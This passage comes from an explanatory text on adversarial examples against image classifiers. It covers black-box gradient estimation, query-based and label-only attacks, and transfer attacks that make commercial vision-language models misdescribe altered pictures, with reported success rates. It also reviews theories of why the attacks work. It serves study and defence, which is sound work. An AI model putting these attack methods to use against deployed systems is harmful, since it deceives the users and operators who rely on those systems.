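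$$\min_r \; -\log\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_t^{(i)}(x+r)\right) + \lambda\|r\|$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the target class, and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one. Suppose there are three networks with equal weights. If one is certain of the target class and the other two give it no chance, the first term is $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$. It reaches 0 only when all three are certain.

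Liu and colleagues sent their pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service, without knowing its model or training data. Most of the untargeted examples worked. Of the targeted examples, 57% of those made on a single network and 76% of those made on the ensemble got labels unrelated to the original picture, which would count as success in an untargeted attack. But only 18% of the ensemble examples got a label close to the intended one. A targeted example has to land in one particular class, and two models may put the boundaries of that class in different places.

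The 18% is also a fairly loose measure. Clarifai used a different set of labels from the substitutes, so the researchers counted labels with a similar meaning.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees every probability can recover the margin between two logits. Softmax divides all the exponentials by the same total, which cancels out:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$$

The margin $h(x)$ is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. For the cat photograph, with cat at 0.665 and dog at 0.245, $h(x) = \ln 0.665 - \ln 0.245$, which is about 1. An untargeted attack succeeds when $h(x)$ falls below 0.

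To find how $h$ depends on one pixel value, the attacker moves that value up and then down by a small amount $\delta$. If $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $g_i$ is the gradient at that value, then

$$h(x \pm \delta e_i) \approx h(x) \pm \delta g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 h_{ii}$$

where $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the first and last terms:

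$$g_i \approx \frac{h(x+\delta e_i) - h(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

A smaller $\delta$ makes the formula more accurate, but an ordinary image file can't record a change of less than one grey level. If $\delta$ is too small, a service that rounds its probabilities may also return the same numbers for both versions.

Estimating a gradient by central finite differences takes two queries for each input value. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception v3 uses, has 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. Ten steps of PGD would take about 5.4 million queries, or about six days at ten queries a second. A white-box attacker gets the same ten gradients from ten backward passes.

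An attacker can use fewer queries by changing pixels in blocks. If the pixels in each 13-by-13 block change together, the image has only 1,587 adjustable values, and estimating a gradient takes 3,174 queries. But this attack can find only blocky perturbations.

### Random directions

Another way to save queries is to change all the pixels at once in random directions. The attacker draws a list $u$ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each pixel value, and measures how $h$ changes along it. After doing this for $m$ such lists, the estimate is

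$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{h(x+\delta u_k) - h(x-\delta u_k)}{2\delta}\, u_k$$

Each fraction is approximately $g \cdot u_k$, the slope along $u_k$. Multiplying each fraction by its $u_k$ and averaging over many draws gives $g$, because the numbers in $u_k$ are independent and have variance 1. Natural evolution strategies, one of the score-based methods that Vassilev and colleagues list, estimate gradients this way.

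With few draws, the estimate is mostly noise. Its useful part has about the same length as $g$, while the noise is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is therefore roughly

$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}$$

On the 299 by 299 image, 50 random directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of only 0.014.

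But an attacker whose budget exceeds the distance to the boundary doesn't need an accurate gradient. If $h$ is linear and the nearest boundary is at distance $d$, a perturbation whose cosine with the true gradient direction is $c$ reaches the boundary at length $d/c$. With an L2 budget of $B$, a cosine of $d/B$ is therefore enough. The table applies this to the average distances that Carlini and Wagner found for Inception v3, with a budget of 5, which is about 2.5 grey levels if spread evenly.

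| Goal | Distance | Cosine needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.32 | 0.064 | about 2,200 |
| Random target | 0.96 | 0.19 | about 20,500 |
| Least likely target | 2.22 | 0.44 | about 132,000 |

These rough calculations treat the network as linear and allow only one estimate, but they suggest why the goal matters so much to a black-box attacker. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a target three times as far away takes about nine times as many. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is plausible for an easy goal and a generous budget, but they specify neither.

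A substitute model can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's. By the formula above, a substitute gradient with a cosine of just 0.1 with the target's gradient is as good as an estimate from about 5,400 queries, so an attacker might start with the substitute and refine the result with queries.

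### Random search

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. In its L-infinity version, it picks a random square in the image and moves every pixel inside it to the edge of the budget, choosing up or down at random for each colour. It then queries the model once and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

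Each attempt uses one query, and a failed attempt leaves the image no worse than before. In Croce and Hein's results for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy by about four fifths as much as all four attacks together, so an attacker who could see only the model's scores would have lost little effectiveness.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only the model's label can't tell whether a small change to the original image has helped. Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already labels differently from the original and moving towards the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, but a targeted attack has to start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, such as a real photograph of a dog if the target is "dog".

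Each step moves the image slightly in a random direction, keeping it about the same distance from the original, and then moves it slightly closer. The attacker queries the model with the result and keeps the step if the label is still wrong (or, in a targeted attack, still the target). Otherwise, the attacker discards the step and tries another. The image moves along the boundary and gradually approaches the original.

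HopSkipJumpAttack replaces most of this wandering with an estimate of which way the boundary faces. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a line from the current image to the original and find where the label changes, by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten queries narrow the location down to about a thousandth of the line.
2. From that point, make small moves in many random directions and query each one. Add up the directions that give the wrong label and subtract those that give the correct one.
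3. Move along the resulting direction, away from the correct class, and shorten the move if the label changes back.

At the boundary, a tiny move can change the label, so each label shows whether that direction leads towards the correct class or away from it. If the boundary is flat and the random directions are far fewer than the pixel values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 80% of what exact scores would give for the same number of directions. (The factor is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.) Most of the disadvantage of seeing only labels comes from having to start far from the original and find the boundary again after every move.

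The starting point also helps explain why HopSkipJumpAttack was much slower on Inception-v4 in targeted attacks. After 10,000 queries, its average distance, spread evenly over a 299 by 299 image, was about 6 grey levels for untargeted attacks and 16 for targeted ones.

The idea is older than deep learning. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters likewise used only the filters' verdicts and needed a very large number of test messages. Anyone who sends that many slightly different messages or pictures to a real service risks a large bill, a rate limit or a blocked account.

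### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Most recent attacks on commercial vision-language models rely on one-shot transfer. The attacker alters a source picture until several open image encoders, usually versions of CLIP, give it and a target picture similar embeddings. The attacker then asks the commercial model to describe the altered picture, and researchers compare the description with the target or the source, as Zini and colleagues did for open models.

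Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, noticed that failed perturbations looked much like uniform noise. About 20% of the models' answers to them were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". At each step, their attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture and moves the crop's embedding towards the target. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogate encoders but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, apparently because the perturbation fitted the surrogates too closely.

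At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, M-Attack achieved its targeted goal on 95% of pictures against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% against Gemini 2.0, 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 works through a problem before answering, but this didn't help much, and it still described the target picture 94% of the time.

The same group tested newer models in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). They found that M-Attack's gradients for two overlapping crops were almost perpendicular, so successive steps hardly reinforced each other. Their improved version averages the gradient over ten crops and aims at both the target and a few similar pictures. The table gives its targeted success rates, using 100 pairs of pictures for the first three columns of results and 1,000 for the last.

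| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not given | not given | 97% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 95% | 88% |

Where the last column has a figure, it is the better guide. In another test with 100 pairs at 16/255, the improved attack scored 58% on GPT-6 Luna instead of 76%. When the researchers added two surrogates that weren't versions of CLIP, success on the three GPT-6 models rose to between 73% and 83%. The 60% for GPT-6 Astra therefore reflects the choice of surrogates as well as the model's robustness.

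Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different language models to score the answers, but that probably doesn't explain changes this large. One possible explanation is that a company's new image encoder happens to resemble CLIP more or less than the old one did.

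The definition of success is fairly generous. A judging model scores how similar the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture are, and any score above 0.3 counts. Only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions contained all the keywords people had chosen for the target picture. The changes are also sometimes visible. People whom Zhao and colleagues told to look for alterations picked out 42% of the pictures altered at 16/255 and 27.4% of those altered at 8/255. They wrongly flagged 2% and 6.9% of the unaltered pictures, respectively.

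*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) is the best source for comparing targeted and untargeted attacks on the same commercial models. It uses three kinds of image encoder as surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with human-written captions.

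| Model | Targeted, ImageNet | Untargeted, ImageNet | Targeted, Flickr30K | Untargeted, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% | 23.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 12.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% | 15.5% | 65.2% |

Untargeted attacks did better in every case, as they had on Clarifai ten years earlier. The Flickr30K rates are lower, perhaps because each picture has five captions that describe it from different angles, so a model's single sentence may match them poorly.

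The untargeted rates for Claude 3.5 are probably too high. CoA, an older attack, hit its target on only 0.1% of ImageNet pictures for both Claude 3.5 and GPT-5, yet it counted as an untargeted success on 36.1% for Claude 3.5 and 5.1% for GPT-5. An attack that weak should rarely make a model misidentify a picture. Claude 3.5 may have worded its descriptions less consistently or commented on the noise, and either could lower the similarity score. Descriptions of pictures with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the 66.7% was due to the attack.

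The comparison also casts doubt on the white-box results that Zini and colleagues reported for open models. Their targeted attack succeeded on 9.2% of pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a budget of about 13 grey levels. The transfer attack reached 32.5% on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a budget of 16 grey levels, without using that model's gradients. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box search was probably weak.

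For untargeted attacks, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 81.7% on the more recent GPT-5.4, 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. Every pixel may change by 1.6 grey levels, and the attack distributes the rest of the budget according to how relevant each region is to a caption. A pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by almost 21 grey levels, so these results aren't comparable with those from attacks that limit every pixel to 8.

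These attacks also work through ordinary chat websites. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

### What real attackers do

The attacks that companies have caught show little sign of these methods. The best evidence is still the commercial phishing-page detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, which attackers evaded using only cropping, masking and blurring. Someone who can blur a logo in a few seconds and check whether the page gets through has little reason to train a substitute model or send thousands of queries.

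However, the sample can't show how common optimised attacks are, because the researchers examined only the uncertain cases that the detector passed to human analysts. A good optimised attack would aim for a confident "harmless" verdict, and a page that got one would not have been in the sample. Adversarial examples made up only about 2% of the sample, but that figure doesn't measure how many phishing pages escaped the detector altogether.

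Fraudsters who target face recognition also use simple methods. Besides the masks and deepfakes that ID.me detected in 2020, Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the company's checks. This was part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Researchers have used more elaborate methods on real security products. One group trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the original, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with digit classifiers. Others found a universal bypass for Cylance's malware detector, and Palo Alto Networks reported evading a deep-learning model that detects traffic between malware and its operators. Vassilev and colleagues class all of these as demonstrations that did not lead to real-world attacks.

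## Why small perturbations change the answer

Attackers can use gradients or queries to find a harmful perturbation, but researchers still disagree about why changing pixels by only a few grey levels can change a classifier's answer. One early explanation needs only a linear classifier and some arithmetic.

### Many small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier with a single logit, which answers "cat" if the logit is positive and "dog" if it is negative:

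$$z = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

A perturbation $r$ changes the logit by $\sum_i w_i r_i$. As in the fast gradient sign method, the logit falls furthest when every value moves by the full budget $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight:

$$\Delta z = -\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = -\epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the L-infinity norm of this perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the shift in the logit can grow in proportion to $n$.

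Suppose a photograph has 150,000 input values, every weight has a size of 0.01, and the logit is +2. The sizes of the weights add up to 1,500. Changing every input value by one grey level, or 1/255, can therefore shift the logit by 1,500/255, or about 5.9. This would take it from +2 to about −3.9 and change the answer from "cat" to "dog".

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The sum of $n$ terms with random signs is typically only $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one term:

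$$\frac{0.01}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}000} \approx 0.015$$

Random changes of one grey level each typically shift the logit by only $5.9/\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or about 0.015. To shift it by 5.9, they would have to be about 387 times larger, or 387 grey levels each, which is more than the whole brightness scale.

The example depends on the original logit being small. With pixel values around 0.5, the absolute values of the terms $w_i x_i$ add up to about 750, so a logit of 2 means the positive and negative terms almost cancel. If the photograph matched the weights better, its logit could be in the hundreds, and a shift of 5.9 wouldn't change the answer.

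A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a linear classifier vulnerable either. If each pixel is replaced by a block of four identical pixels and every weight is divided by four, every photograph keeps its logit and the largest possible shift is still 5.9, although $n$ is four times as large. A linear classifier is vulnerable when the sum of its weights' absolute values is large compared with the logits of real images. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

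Neural networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and the success of the one-step attack suggests that the same argument applies. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. Two such networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. This fits the argument, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights and so training on it rarely exposes a network to changes that do.

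Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The low success rate of one-step targeted attacks on Inception v3 also suggests that the loss is quite nonlinear within the relevant distance. Linearity still explains how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that allow this.

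### Distances in high-dimensional space

Another group of explanations starts from the space of possible images. Suppose a picture is pure static, with $n = 150{,}528$ independent random values between 0 and 1, and a classifier calls it "light" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Two of these pictures are typically $\sqrt{n/6}$, or about 158, apart in L2 norm. But 95% of pictures are less than 0.57 from the classifier's boundary, whatever $n$ is. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size is less than half a grey level per value.

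Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review several theorems that apply this to classifiers. One, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers any classifier that assigns less than half of the space to class $i$. An image from that class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

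$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U_i$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space. For static spread evenly over the whole space, $U_i$ is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%.

Real photographs are not spread evenly. If a class occupied only half of the range in each of the 150,528 dimensions, its density would be $2^{150{,}528}$. The formula would then give no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reached about 182, which is more than the typical distance between two pictures of static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes. As the resolution rose, the share of the space each class occupied fell exponentially, so the theorem guarantees little for real images.

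Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Real classes seem to meet this condition, so robust classifiers might exist. The condition doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because the regions also have to be far enough apart.

Attacks became easier as the resolution rose, on both ordinary networks and networks trained for robustness. Targeted attacks became easier too, and the extra distortion they needed over untargeted ones shrank. Higher dimension alone can't explain this, because a network could average each block of pixels and classify the smaller picture, and an attacker would then need about the same mean squared change at both resolutions. The added vulnerability probably comes from how networks use the extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues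 leave open whether the cause is the data, the networks or both.

Ilyas and colleagues object to purely geometric explanations because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same images. People also classify those images without being fooled by such small changes.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply geometry to the networks instead of the data. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill with the participation ratio:

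$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region of images assigned to one class spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class spanned about 10. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly every dimension, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it. CLIP's regions also spanned nearly every dimension, and the region for a caption of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

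These figures probably overstate the case somewhat. The samples start as static, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so the high ratio partly reflects how little the search had to change each one. Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances for a simplified, egg-shaped class region. The average squared distance from a random picture fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for one that filled every dimension. That is still a distance of about 7, roughly four times the largest L2 norm that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10, so the simplified model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size.

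The better evidence is a comparison of 18 networks, in which those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had class regions with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs. This correlation doesn't show whether lowering the regions' dimension would make a network robust or whether something else in training causes both.

### Networks with random weights

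Several theorems show that networks have adversarial examples even before training. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that a fully connected network with random weights, in which each layer is narrower than the one before, usually has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ of an input $x$ with $n$ values. That distance is about the size of a typical pixel value. For a 224 by 224 colour image with values around 0.5, it is 0.5, which spread evenly would change each value by a third of a grey level. These figures leave out a constant and a logarithmic factor. Later proofs removed the restriction on width.

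Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended the results to these networks. Let the input have $c$ channels at each position, as a colour image has three. Daniely's more general theorem assumes that

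- the first layer is convolutional, and its random weights have no preferred direction,
- every activation function $\sigma$, the nonlinear step in a layer, is odd, so $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$,
- $c$ is even.

The remaining layers can have any width, depth and weights. For any number $\tau$, with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, either the output is exactly 0 or some input with the opposite answer lies within

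$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{c-2}}\,\|x\|_{\text{sp}}$$

The spectral norm $\|x\|_{\text{sp}}$ is at most $\|x\|$, and much smaller if different positions have unrelated contents.

The proof starts from a symmetry. The weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the channel values of the input has the same effect as drawing a new random network. Because the activations are odd, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so half of all rotations give a positive answer and half a negative one. By concentration of measure, almost every rotation is then close to one that gives the opposite answer.

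The bound is loose at realistic sizes. A probability of 95% requires a $\tau$ of 10.9. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values, and with that many channels the guaranteed distance is at most 39% of the image's norm. It is about 3% if the image has 196 such patches with unrelated contents. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations of real photographs were much smaller. Daniely proved a similar result for the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, in networks of fixed depth with enough channels in every layer.

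Daniely's proofs don't provide a way to find the adversarial example. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that one gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step doesn't grow with the size of the image, which brings the distance from the image to the adversarial example down to the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, essentially the smallest possible. This result requires stronger assumptions than Daniely's. The depth must be fixed, the number of channels must not increase too much from layer to layer, each layer must have enough channels for the size of the image, and the activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.

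A simplified version of their proof follows the gradient continuously and resembles the linear argument above. They show that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$, the gradient's length is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The slope therefore stays at or above $2C/3$ over that distance, and the output changes by at least

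$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so the sign flips.

These theorems are about random networks, which nobody uses as classifiers. They don't cover the effects of training, which could widen the gap between the logits of different classes or make the slopes flatter or steeper. They do show that small perturbations can change a network's output without any flaw in the training data or the training method.

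### Too little data or too few parameters

A third possibility is that networks fit the noise in a limited training sample. Ilyas and colleagues describe a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples proportional to the square root of the input dimension. Noise in a small sample leaves a small error in every weight. The effects of these errors mostly cancel on ordinary images, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

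Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The pixel values were −1 and +1 with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

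Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke made a related argument about parameters in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider a network with $p$ parameters that fits $N$ noisy training examples, each with $n$ input values, more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs satisfy a concentration condition and the parameters aren't too large, the network's steepest slope must be at least about

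$$\sqrt{\frac{Nn}{p}}$$

A network may need only about $N$ parameters to fit $N$ training examples with $n$ values each, but about $Nn$ to fit them smoothly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 154 million parameters. A ResNet18 has about 11 million, which raises the minimum slope of its fit by a factor of 3.7, ignoring constants.

The theorem gives only a minimum network size. A larger network could fit the data smoothly, but ordinary training might not find that fit. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued similarly that deep networks can represent functions that resist perturbations, but that standard training doesn't require networks to learn them. Adversarial perturbations also seem to contain information that applies to new images, which is an objection to blaming overfitting in general.

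### Features, not bugs

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

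It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon}\, y \cdot f(x+r)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.5 with the correct class, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8. The feature is useful on ordinary images, but under attack its agreement falls to −0.3, so it points to the wrong class. A feature that starts at 0.5 and can fall by only 0.1 is robust. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it optimizes only for accuracy on unaltered images. The non-robust feature might be a faint texture that a person would never notice.

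To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels all looked wrong or random:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with another.
3. Perturb the image slightly, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the altered image with the new class, so that what still looks like a dog might have the label "cat".
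5. Train a new network on only these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the new networks' test accuracy.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

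Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because, under a fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images is associated with the wrong class. A network that learned to recognise visible dogs would therefore mislabel every test dog and score close to 0%. The new network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

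In another experiment, they used a network already trained to resist attacks to rebuild the training images, keeping mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With an L-infinity budget of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Changing the data alone therefore helps, but only against small perturbations.

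### Replies and further experiments

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled images, so some of the accuracy there comes from such traces. After training on the images labelled by a fixed rule, it scored 6.81%, below chance, so such traces do not explain the result in the last row of the table.

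*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A network trained only on those labelled pictures then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the first network, which is known as distillation.

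Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that only useful features could pass from one network to another in this way. A network that mistakes green backgrounds for frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on its labels will learn a link between green and frogs that often holds. This seems a fair answer, and an experiment in Nakkiran's reply supports it.

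Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. The attack minimised

$$L(f(x+r), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x+r), y)$$

The first term pushes the network under attack towards the target class $t$, while the second keeps ten other networks on the correct class $y$. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the test accuracy of a new network trained on the altered images with their target labels, again using a fixed rule.

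| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

In both cases the new network learned from labels given by the original one, so distillation should have worked equally well if it needed only agreement with a trained network. It failed on Nakkiran's examples, which are bugs of one particular network, because their perturbations contained nothing that other networks also used. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the dataset alone causes them.

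There is still some doubt about how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them. It reports that they become largely useless when the network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They may therefore be more like shortcuts for assigning labels than general information about what the pictures contain.

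### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 1,000 outputs can have only 1,000 perpendicular directions. But most features are absent from most images, so the network can store many more than 1,000 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

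Overlapping directions interfere. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and its direction overlaps with the target feature's by $o_i$, the target appears to have an extra strength of

$$\sum_i a_i o_i$$

Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05. On a normal image only a few of them are present, and the network can learn to ignore the resulting error. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.1 adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 to the target. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

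Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When each feature was present less often, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when they arranged features in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

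The evidence from a full-sized network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each of a layer's outputs as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But one-step adversarial examples raised it only to 128, so a large increase may reflect the strength of the PGD attack rather than what is needed to cause an error.

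Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples. A linear classifier has no hidden layer in which features could share directions, yet the one-step attack caused one to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, based on evidence from small models and vision transformers.

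### Predictions about transfer and training

These explanations overlap, and several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about transfer and about what better training could achieve. The theorems on geometry, random weights and parameters don't cover transfer, so their transfer entries in the table are inferences from the arguments.

| Explanation | Transfer between networks | What training could do |
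|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Yes, if they learn similar weights | Reduce total weight, or use less linear parts |
| High-dimensional geometry | Errors are nearby for both, but not necessarily the same ones | Help only if classes are compact and far apart |
| Random weights | Almost none | Unknown |
| Too little data | Mainly between networks with the same training data | Use more data and avoid overfitting |
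| Too few parameters | No clear prediction | Use larger networks, if training finds the smooth fit |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if they learn the same features | Stop using some features, which may cost accuracy |
| Superposition | Yes, if they arrange features similarly | Reduce sharing, which costs capacity |

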